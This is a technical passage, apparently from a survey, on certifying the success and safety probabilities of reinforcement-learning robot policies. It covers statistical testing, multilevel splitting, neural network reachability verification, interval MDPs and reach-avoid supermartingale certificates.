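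Newer sequential methods mostly compare two policies, and the better one may still fall short of the required 0.95. Snyder and colleagues report up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, a useful reduction because robot studies typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, partly because it gives credit for progress through the task. Partial credit helps show which policy is better, but a task requirement counts only complete successes.

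### What the runs have to be like

All these formulas treat each run as a toss of the same weighted coin, so they require independent runs, a fixed policy, and starting states drawn from the distribution the agent will face in use. Meeting these conditions on real robots takes considerable effort.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements, for tasks such as coring an apple. The networks learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the statistics of testing them are the same. The team ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. In simulation, it generally ran 200 for each combination.

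The people running the real trials didn't know which policy they were testing. They set up the objects to match a picture laid over the camera view, then ran every policy from that arrangement in random order before moving to the next arrangement. A change in the light during the day would affect all the policies about equally. Other staff checked about 27% of the records and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the recorded success rate. A discrepancy of that size is tolerable when comparing policies, but it is almost half of the 5% failure rate that a 0.95 requirement permits.

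Fifty trials are also too few for such a requirement. Even if all 50 succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is only 94.2% at 95% confidence. The TRI team wanted to know which training method works better and chose hard tasks, aiming for success rates of around 50%.

The tester also has to decide what "as in use" means. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over a stated distribution of environments, which may include different objects, positions, lighting and table textures. The bound holds only for that distribution. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) makes the same point about ordinary programs, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

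The policy must stay frozen, because any change makes it a different policy. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a small repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can rule this out. The problem is at least as serious for a network, because further training to fix one failure can change its behaviour in every state.

Tests in simulation also depend on how faithful the simulator is, and the discrepancies aren't always where one would expect. In the TRI team's experiments, turning a mug the right way up worked better on the real robot than in simulation. The likely reason was the clock. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, even if the robot was about to succeed, whereas human operators let it finish. When the team cut the real runs off at the same time, the success rate was similarly low. (How a guarantee holds up when the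 environment itself changes is a separate question, which comes later.)

Testing can support a requirement like "never enter an unsafe state" only if the requirement has a time limit. Without one, a safe run never finishes, because a robot that has been safe for an hour may still fall in the next. Counting unfinished runs as failures, which works for "reach the goal", would therefore count every run as a failure.

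### Choosing among checkpoints

Engineers save a policy network at regular intervals during training. If they test these checkpoints one after another and release the first that passes, the bound doesn't hold, because it applies only to a checkpoint chosen before testing. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, each with a true success probability just below 0.95. Each has nearly a 5% chance of succeeding in all 59 test runs, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. With 100 such checkpoints, a false pass is almost certain.

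The simplest correction is to separate selection from certification. The tester can compare the checkpoints in any way, choose one, and then apply the 59-run test to it with fresh runs. If the chosen policy fails, the tester can't just test the runner-up with another 59 runs, because that would reintroduce the problem.

A tester who wants to test several checkpoints can divide the permitted error rate among them. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of m checkpoints gets an error rate of α/m, so the total chance of a false pass stays below α. The number of runs each checkpoint needs grows slowly with m, because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate. With 20 checkpoints, each needs 117 runs without a failure instead of 59, and with 1,000 checkpoints each needs 194. The tester doesn't have to know the number of checkpoints in advance. If the first gets an error rate of α/2, the second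 α/4, the third α/8 and so on, the total can never exceed α. The first checkpoint then needs 72 runs, and each later one needs 13 or 14 more than the one before.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) applies both corrections. The researchers look for the policy that lets a team of robots cooperate with the least communication. After an initial selection, they test the remaining candidates on fresh scenarios and compute Clopper–Pearson bounds that hold for all of them simultaneously. They need joint bounds because they choose among the passing candidates after seeing the results.

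### Twelve policies and a pass mark

GS and colleagues applied these methods to reinforcement learning. They trained four policies, each with a different algorithm, on each of three simulated tasks. In one task a four-legged robot has to run, and in each of the other two a different robot has to reach a goal. They then froze the twelve networks and ran each one 10,000 times under every test condition. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the task or exceeded a safety budget. The pass mark was a failure probability of at most 5%, at 90% confidence shared among nine noise settings.

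Without noise, two of the twelve policies passed. Both were trained with an algorithm that penalises unsafe behaviour. One failed in 0.81% of its runs, with an upper bound of 1.04%, and the other in 2.87%, with an upper bound of 3.28%. On the third task, the policy trained with the same algorithm failed in 4.60% of its runs, but its upper bound was 5.10%, just over the 5% limit. Without the correction for nine settings, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

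The definition of failure affected certification more than the statistics did. A tester who measured only task completion would have certified one of the running policies, which succeeded in 98.5% of trials but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of them.

The sample was large enough to give bounds within about one percentage point of the observed rates. The policies are single networks trained end to end, so the experiments contradict any claim that monolithic agents can't have statistical guarantees. But the guarantees are narrow. One of the two passing policies failed in 38.9% of runs when the testers added moderate noise to its observations. GS and colleagues trained each policy once, so their bounds apply only to these networks, not to others the algorithm might produce.

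### When failures must be very rare

Engineers knew the limits of testing long before anyone used neural networks to control robots. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a flight computer required to have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one fails would take an average of 114 years.

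Repairing the program after each failure and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from a real program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a system has run for t hours without a failure. The observer should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to the system running for another s hours without one. After a thousand hours without a failure, the probability of another thousand is therefore one half, and the observer can have very little confidence in another billion.

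In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule for tests without failures to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't use test-driving to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths before release.

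Robotaxi companies have since collected many of those miles after release. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This is ample data for comparing crashes and injuries, but not deaths. At the 2016 benchmark rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely establish that the cars do better. If Waymo updated its software during this period, the miles also weren't all driven by one frozen policy.

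A simulator makes larger numbers of test runs practical. Three million runs of 100 steps each take 300 million steps, about ten times as many as Neary and colleagues' monolithic agent needed for training in the grid labyrinth. Testing against a requirement of one failure in a billion would take a thousand times as many steps.

### Multiplying the way to a rare failure

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure from far fewer simulated runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. The idea is that a robot has to get close to disaster before disaster happens. The tester chooses a score for how close a run has come, such as the smallest distance between the robot and the lava, and a series of levels that get closer and closer to failure. Then

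P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

Each factor on the right is the probability of getting to the next level, given that the run has reached the one before.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) explains the procedure for simulated driving. The tester starts with N runs and discards those that never reach the first level. The remaining fraction estimates the first factor. To get back to N runs, the tester copies surviving runs up to the moment they reached the level and simulates the rest of each copy with new random events. The tester repeats these steps to estimate each later factor, until some runs fail.

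If six factors are each about one in ten, the failure probability is about one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level (6,000 in all), the estimate has a typical relative error of about 23% in the ideal case where all the runs are independent. Plain testing would need over 18 million runs to be equally precise.

The levels in multilevel splitting don't have to be known in advance. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) treats the whole driving policy as a black box and uses an adaptive version of the method, which discards a fixed fraction of the runs at each step and sets the next level accordingly. Multilevel splitting multiplies probabilities, as one would for the components of a decomposed system, but it divides only the calculation into parts. The same network controls the car from start to finish, and nobody has to retrain it or define subtasks for it.

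However, the result is weaker than a Clopper–Pearson bound. Copies of the same run share a history, so they aren't independent, and the actual error can be much larger than in the ideal case. Choosing runs by their score can also make the estimate too low. If the robot usually fails by edging towards the lava but occasionally lurches into it from a metre away, the tester may discard all the runs that were about to lurch. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run, which rules out most tests on real hardware, and any error in how the simulator models near-disasters carries over into the estimate.

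### What a pass leaves open

A test can show that a policy fails too often without showing why. The TRI team found two simulated tasks on which a network with broad prior training did worse than one trained for that task alone. On the first, turning a cup upside down, recordings showed that the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. On the second, stacking plates, the team watched the failures but found no systematic pattern. After a result like the second, an engineer knows that the policy needs work, but not which states to train on.

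The bound also applies only to the starting states in the test, and if the tester draws them at random, it applies only to their average success probability. To show with 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.95 from every one of 1,600 starting states, a tester would need 203 runs from each state, or 324,800 in total, with no failures. That is feasible in a simulator. But a robot with a continuous position has infinitely many starting states, so a tester can't run the agent from every one. Extending the bound to untested states requires an assumption about how the success probability varies between states, which the tester can't prove from the runs alone.

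## Can a trained network be checked against a model of its environment?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover infinitely many starting states, because it can handle them in groups. Such a proof needs both the trained network and a mathematical model of how the environment responds to each action. In reachability analysis, a program uses them to compute where every run that starts in a given region could be at each step up to the horizon.

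### Moving a box of states

The simplest region is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. At each step, the program works out the range of actions the network could output for states in the box, then computes a new box that contains every state those actions could lead to. If no box touches the lava before the horizon, no run from the first box can touch it. If the last box lies inside the goal, every run from the first box ends at the goal.

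The program makes its boxes larger than necessary because a box that is too small would make the proof wrong. For example, part of a network might compute ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For any x between 0 and 1, the result is 1. A program that bounds the two terms separately finds that the first is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. It then bounds the difference between 0 and 2 because it doesn't account for both terms containing the same x. Splitting the range of x in half and bounding the terms separately on each half narrows the result to between 0.5 and 1.5.

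The error grows when the network's output feeds back into its next input. Suppose a robot is at position x, measured from the middle of a corridor, and at each step the network moves it by −x/2, so its distance from the middle halves. If the program separately bounds x between −1 and 1 and the move between −0.5 and 0.5, it puts the new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the robot is within 0.001 of the middle, but the computed range extends almost 58 units each way.

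Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools often had this problem, because they used boxes and analysed the network and the dynamics separately. Later tools approximate the network's action as a formula in the state, plus a small error term. In the corridor, the formula −x/2 cancels half of x, and the computed region shrinks as it should. Tools can also split the starting box into smaller ones, but must then analyse each one separately.

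If a box touches the lava, the result is inconclusive, because real runs may never reach the part of the box that touches it. The program can then refine the analysis or search for an actual run that fails.

### How hard one decision is to check

Each ReLU neuron is either "off" and outputs zero, or "on" and passes its input through. If n neurons could be in either state, there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Within each pattern the network is a linear function, which is easy to check, but a program may have to check a great many patterns.

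Checking whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to confirm, but finding one is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set built from one of these problems. Its designer generates a random logical formula and builds a network with one input per variable. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. The network has a counterexample precisely when some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also quickly determine whether such a formula can be made true.

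Verification is still possible despite being NP-complete, because going through all the patterns eventually gives an answer. NP-completeness is also a poor guide to how long a particular network takes to check. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons each, giving up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. The original checks on them nevertheless took between seconds and days, apart from a few that never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

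The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the cases that remain undecided. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the questions about it are narrow, such as whether small changes to certain pixels of one picture can change the answer. Smaller networks can still be hard to check. On six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 checks (5%), and the rate for one of the six was 14%.

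The running program can also differ slightly from the network in the proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds at every operation. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could therefore fail when the program runs.

### From one decision to a whole run

One way to check a policy's successive decisions together is to join copies of the network into one large network, so that each copy's output affects the next copy's input. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built a tool called whiRL that does this, described in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. For t decisions by a network of n neurons, the worst-case number of patterns rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ.

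Eliyahu and colleagues applied whiRL to three policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. One of them, Aurora, is a network of 48 neurons that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They modeled the internet loosely, requiring only that Aurora's record of recent conditions shift by one entry per step and that any new conditions fit the scenario being checked. A proof therefore holds for every such sequence of conditions, but a counterexample may describe conditions that never occur.

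One requirement was that Aurora must not keep up its sending rate forever while the connection is losing many packets. whiRL found no violation with up to eight steps. The check took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six and hours for seven or eight. With nine steps it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Another requirement was that Aurora should eventually speed up on an excellent connection. whiRL found a two-step counterexample in which Aurora slows to the minimum rate and stays there.

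Pensieve, which has 384 neurons, chooses the picture quality of streamed video. whiRL proved that, for two to eight steps, Pensieve doesn't keep choosing high quality on a very slow connection. whiRL also found cases where, on a fast connection, Pensieve streams a whole video of up to 36 seconds at the lowest quality, apart from the preloaded opening. The longest of these checks took about an hour. DeepRM, which has 20 neurons and schedules computing jobs, met one of four requirements and violated the other three at the first decision.

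These results apply to modified versions of the three systems. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it, and they trained deterministic versions of Pensieve and DeepRM. whiRL can't handle stochastic policies, and its answers contain no probabilities.

For robots and vehicles, the model has to include the physics. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four reachability tools on 12 control tasks. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. In one task, a robot has six seconds to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its network outputs an action every 0.2 seconds. The organisers supplied two networks of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with a method that uses whole sets of states instead of single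 ones.

| Tool | Standard network | Network trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds, 640 starting boxes | 22 seconds, 25 starting boxes |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 8 seconds |

Training can therefore make a large difference to how hard a policy is to verify, even when its size stays the same.

Long runs are hard to verify even for small networks. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the controller makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds. CORA completed the proof only after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of starting states by volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent decisions make the computed regions too large.

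No tool has solved the spacecraft docking task, whose controller was also trained by reinforcement learning. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and must keep the spacecraft within a speed limit that depends on its distance from the other craft. Simulated runs look stable, but the region that CORA computes "explodes over time". JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit's curved shape, since the network and the physics are fairly simple.

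### Adding probabilities

All these proofs show that every run succeeds, which is stricter than requiring success with probability 0.95. On a slippery floor, the analysis would have to include the run in which the robot slips at every step. If that run ends in the lava, the policy fails the check, even if it happens only once in a billion attempts.

To include probabilities, a program can divide the continuous state space into a finite number of cells. For each cell, it computes the lowest and highest probability of moving to each other cell in one step, over all the states in the cell. If the network chooses different actions in different parts of the cell, the program lists the bounds for each action. The result is an interval MDP, an MDP whose transition probabilities are ranges. Because the policy is already fixed, the choices left open in this model represent uncertainty about where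 in the cell the robot is, rather than decisions by the robot.

The program then works backwards from the deadline. Let Wₖ(c) be the worst-case probability of reaching the target within k steps from cell c. Target cells always have the value 1 and unsafe cells 0. Every other cell has W₀(c) = 0 and

Wₖ₊₁(c) = min Σ P(c′) Wₖ(c′), summed over all cells c′

The minimum is over every set of probabilities P that fits the ranges and adds up to 1. Suppose the robot moves from a cell to the goal with a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, to the lava with 0.05 to 0.2, and to a corridor with 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose also that the corridor's worst-case value is 0.8. The minimum occurs when the lava has its highest probability, 0.2, and the goal has its lowest, 0.6. The corridor gets the remaining 0.2, so the value is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76. Taking the maximum instead of the minimum gives an upper bound on the success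 probability.

The analysis can be inconclusive if the ranges are wide. Suppose a robot has to survive ten steps, and in every cell its probability of surviving the next step is between 0.990 and 0.998. Its success probability is then between 0.990¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.980, so the policy may or may not meet a requirement of 0.95. Smaller cells contain more similar states, which narrows the range. If the range for the same policy narrows to 0.995 to 0.997, the success probability is between 0.951 and 0.970, which meets the requirement.

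The lower bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the robot is at the worst point of its cell at every step, even if no real run could follow such a path. This pessimism matters more over long horizons. To prove a success probability of 0.95 over ten steps, the program needs a lower bound of about 0.9949 per step. Over 100 steps it needs about 0.9995, which leaves about a tenth as much room per step for actual failures and overestimates of the failure probability combined.

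*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, applies a related method to controllers with a fault that makes each action happen twice with probability 0.2. The physics is otherwise known and deterministic. Their program, MOSAIC, splits each box of states until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. It then computes one box for where the piece goes if the action happens once, with probability 0.8, and another for if it happens twice. The probabilities are exact, so the model is an ordinary MDP, and the only open choice is which piece of the box contains the true state. The highest failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the real one.

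Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, each a single network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. One balances a pendulum, which has two state variables, and the other balances a pole on a cart, which has four. MOSAIC computed upper bounds on the probability of failure within seven steps. For the pendulum, the MDP had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. For the cart, the MDP had up to 75,000 states, and the analysis took about 30 minutes. The bound was zero for some regions of starting states, and refinement found more such regions. Bacci and Parker computed no lower bounds on the failure probability, so they couldn't measure how much the upper bounds overestimated it elsewhere.

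Seven steps is very short compared with the training runs, which lasted up to 1,000. The calculation is hard because it has to cover whole regions of starting states. For one exact starting state it would be easy, since two possible outcomes per step give at most 128 runs in seven steps.

whiRL and MOSAIC both analysed single policies trained end to end, so such policies are not opaque to verification in principle. MOSAIC's bounds are also guarantees of the kind a task requirement calls for, although only for staying safe over a few steps.

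### Many variables and unknown physics

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 cells, four give 10,000 and twelve give a trillion. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that this growth and the difficulty of representing a real environment with a finite model have led researchers to prefer other methods.

Reachability analysis does better because it follows only the states that runs can reach. In the 2026 competition, CORA verified a quadrotor with twelve state variables in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 starting boxes and almost an hour. JuliaReach could complete the proof only for a starting box with sides a hundredth as long. All three results are for a deterministic model and give no probabilities.

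If the physics is only partly known, an interval MDP can use wider probability ranges. In the five-step corridor, if engineers know only that the chance of slipping is between 1% and 2% per step, the success probability is between 0.904 and 0.951. To find out whether it exceeds 0.95, they have to measure the floor more precisely. Using smaller cells doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about the floor. If the limits on the slip chance come from measurements, the result has a confidence level, as a test result does.

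### When the policy sees through a camera

Networks that take camera images as input pose a different problem. To compute a network's possible outputs across a region of positions, the program needs a description of the images the robot's camera could produce there. These images depend on light, dirt, shadows and much else, and nobody has an exact formula for them.

Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sort existing approaches into three groups. The most direct is to model the sensor, either with equations or with another learned network, and verify the perception network together with this model. Ladner and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A generator network turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing variations in the surroundings,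 into an artificial picture. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

Engineers can also write a contract for the perception network, for example that its estimate of the aircraft's position is never wrong by more than a metre. They then prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the contract holds. This avoids modelling the camera, but the proof gives no failure probability if the network sometimes breaks the contract.

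Watson and colleagues use a third approach, which replaces the camera and the perception network with a table of frequencies. They take pictures from each state s, run the network on them and count how often it gives each estimate y. If C(s, y) is the count, the model assumes that in state s the network gives the estimate y with probability

C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′), summed over all estimates y′

Combining a trained network with a finite-state model of its environment produces an ordinary Markov chain, which a program such as PRISM can solve. The network can be of any size, because the analysis uses only its outputs.

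They applied this to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for guiding aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures and 54% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues made a separate table for each. When the aircraft started well aligned with a probability of at least 0.9, the worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 steps was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. A single table for all pictures gave 0.307. If the aircraft had to avoid straying too far with a probability of at least 0.95, the system would pass in bright light but fail under the single table, which also understates the risk in the dark.

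The table is weaker evidence than a proof about the network. Its entries are estimates from a limited number of pictures, and their errors carry over into the result. The model also draws a new estimate at every step, which treats the network's mistakes as independent given the state. But successive pictures from a real camera look alike, so a shadow that causes one mistake will probably cause the same mistake a moment later. Repeated identical mistakes can steer an aircraft off a taxiway much faster than scattered ones.

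A contract on the accuracy of TaxiNet's estimate is possible only because TaxiNet passes that estimate to a separate, conventional controller. A policy that turns images directly into actions has no such estimate. Engineers could still build a table for it by counting how often it chooses each action in each state, provided that it has no memory and the states are few enough. Later work on components applies learned models of this general kind to agents that see only images.

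### What changes if the agent has parts

Unknown physics and missing camera models make a component as hard to verify as a monolithic agent. If nobody knows how slippery the floor is in the lava room, nobody will find out by training a separate network for that room. The number of state variables also stays the same unless the component can ignore some of them.

Checking a component is also NP-complete if it is a ReLU network. Splitting the agent makes each network easier to check only if the networks become smaller or simpler, which they didn't in the grid labyrinth.

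Splitting the agent into components can make checking much easier because each check covers a shorter horizon. In the worst case, checking 40 decisions by a network of n neurons involves 2⁴⁰ⁿ patterns, whereas checking four components for ten decisions each involves 4 × 2¹⁰ⁿ. When whiRL was used to check Aurora, four steps took minutes and nine took more than a day. Each component's analysis also starts afresh from its entry conditions, so overestimates from earlier rooms don't accumulate.

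Engineers can divide the proof for a monolithic agent in the same way. They can show that every run from region A enters region B within ten steps, and then start a new analysis from B. B must be simple to describe, and the policy must reliably reach it and succeed from there. In a decomposed agent, a component's exit conditions are a candidate for B, because the component is rewarded in training for reaching them. A monolithic policy's runs may follow many different routes, leaving no convenient B. Engineers could also reward the monolithic policy for passing through B, but they would have to choose the intermediate goals themselves, as the designers of a decomposed agent do.

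## Can a proof be attached to a single end-to-end policy?

Reachability analysis and interval MDPs follow a policy step by step, so their overestimates can grow with the horizon. A certificate avoids this because checking it involves only a single step from each state, yet the resulting bound holds for runs of any length.

### A number that tends to fall

The standard certificate for reaching a target safely is the reach-avoid supermartingale, which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. It is a function V that gives each state a number, roughly a measure of danger, and it must meet four conditions:

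- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state, where β is some number greater than 1.
- In every state outside the target where V is below β, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

"Supermartingale" is the mathematical term for a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. If V meets all four conditions, then from every starting state the policy reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least

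1 − 1/β

A requirement of 0.95 therefore needs β = 20.

To prove this, we stop each run as soon as it reaches the target or V reaches β. Until then V falls in expectation, so the average of V over all runs never rises above 1. If a fraction q of the runs stop with V at β or higher, they contribute at least qβ to the average, and the others can't contribute a negative amount. So qβ ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1/β. Every run that enters an unsafe state before the target is one of these runs, because V is at least β in unsafe states.

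A run also stops eventually with probability 1. V starts at no more than 1, can't go below 0, and falls by at least ε on average at each step until the run stops, so a run takes at most 1/ε steps on average. All runs outside the fraction q therefore reach the target.

### A walk between danger and the goal

Suppose a robot starts on square 5 of a line. At each step it moves up one square with probability 0.7 and down one with probability 0.3. Its target is square 10, and square 0 is unsafe. Try the function

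V(x) = 2^(5−x)

It equals 1 at the start, halves with each step up and doubles with each step down. From square x, its expected next value is

0.7 × V(x)/2 + 0.3 × 2V(x) = 0.95 V(x)

so V shrinks by 5% per step in expectation. On square 0 it equals 32. The robot therefore reaches the target with probability at least 1 − 1/32, or about 0.969.

The definition requires V to fall by a fixed amount, not a percentage. Before the target, V is lowest on square 9, where it is 1/16. 5% of that is about 0.003, which can serve as ε. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists both versions of the condition and explains how to convert one into the other.

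This walk is simple enough to solve exactly, and its true success probability is about 0.986. The bound of 0.969 is lower mainly because V is also a valid certificate for less favourable walks. V falls in expectation whenever the probability of stepping up is more than two thirds, so the bound must hold for all those walks. At exactly two thirds, the true success probability is 0.970.

A steeper function gives a better bound. With a base of 2.3 instead of 2, V still falls by about 0.6% per step and equals 64 on square 0, which proves 0.984. The base must stay below 7/3, where V stops falling. A small part of the gap also arises because the proof counts V as zero for successful runs, although V is slightly above zero on square 10. The ideal certificate would be proportional to the probability of failing from each state, but if those probabilities were known, no certificate would be needed.

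A loose certificate has the advantage of tolerating some error in the model. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, search for certificates that hold over a stated range of uncertain transition probabilities. Their program handles only systems described by polynomials, and they tested it on random walks.

A policy may meet its requirement even if a search finds no certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), covers systems whose states can be listed, even if the list is infinite. It proves that a more elaborate kind of certificate always exists when the requirement holds with probability 1, and that for other requirements there are certificates whose bounds come as close as desired to the true probability. However, the proof doesn't provide a practical way to find a certificate, and it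 doesn't cover a robot with a continuous position, whose states can't be listed.

### Training a second network as the certificate

Nobody can guess a formula like 2^(5−x) for a neural policy that controls a pendulum, so researchers train a second network to serve as V, then check it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the network together with its conditions a neural proof.

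Žikelić and colleagues use two programs in a loop. The learner samples states and adjusts the network wherever it breaks a condition. If V is 1.2 in a starting state, for instance, the learner incurs a penalty of 0.2. The verifier then has to establish the conditions for infinitely many states. It lays a grid over them and tests a stricter version of the fourth condition at each grid point x:

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK

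Here τ is the grid spacing, and K limits how quickly the expected fall in V can change between a grid point and the states around it. If the expected fall at a grid point is more than τK, V is also expected to fall at every state nearby. The program calculates K from the steepness of V, the policy and the environment's dynamics. Random disturbances are continuous too, so the program divides their range into pieces, bounds V on each piece and weights each bound by the probability of its piece.

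When a grid point fails the test, the verifier can refine the grid or send the point back to the learner as a counterexample. The loop ends when every test passes or time runs out. If every test passes, the bound holds no matter how the learner found V. It covers every starting state and an unlimited horizon, and it has no confidence level. By comparison, Bacci and Parker's program bounded the failure probability on similarly small control tasks over only seven steps.

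The method needs an exact model of the dynamics and the disturbances. The policy's output, such as a steering force, must also change gradually with the state, so a policy that switches abruptly between "left" and "right" doesn't qualify. Cao and colleagues point out that the method also assumes disturbances can't push the system out of the region where V is defined. This assumption usually fails for a bounded region when the disturbances are normally distributed, because they have no maximum size. Engineers can avoid this problem by also requiring V to be at least β everywhere outside the region.

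### Very high probabilities

A stricter requirement makes V steeper. For a required probability of 0.95, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to 20 in the nearest unsafe state, and for 0.999999 it has to rise to a million over the same distance. A steeper V has a larger K and therefore needs a finer grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. For a requirement of 0.999999, the logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In an example with a requirement of 0.9999, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so a system with two state variables needs over 3,600 times fewer cells. They also calculate steepness more accurately, lowering the limit on one small network's steepness from 10 with the earlier method to 4.

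With these improvements, Badings and colleagues consistently verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Supporting the same figure by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about three million runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the starting states used in the test. The policies came from ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, although the learner could adjust them during the loop.

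### Changing the policy to fit the proof

Adjusting the policy often matters more than improving the search for a certificate. Žikelić and colleagues trained policies for three simulated tasks with 100 rounds of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then continued training each policy jointly with its certificate. The highest success probabilities they certified were 93.3% for a simple system with two state variables, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding two obstacles.

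They then repeated the experiment with policies trained for only 20 rounds. When they froze the policies and trained only the certificates, all three attempts failed. When the learner could also change the policies, it certified 96.7% on the simple system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. The experiment shows that a certificate can guide training towards a policy that is easier to verify. It doesn't prove that the frozen policies were bad, because an unsuccessful search for a certificate is inconclusive.

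In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the check into training. They divide the state space into cells and calculate the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell. The training loss is the weighted sum of these violations, so once it reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and no separate verifier is needed. The same loss can also train the policy. The systems run in continuous time, so the expected value of V has to fall at every moment instead of at every step.

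The table gives the time Kong and colleagues needed to certify a success probability of 0.95.

| System | State variables | What the program trained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | certificate | 7 minutes |
| Pendulum | 2 | policy and certificate | 5 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | certificate | 11 minutes |
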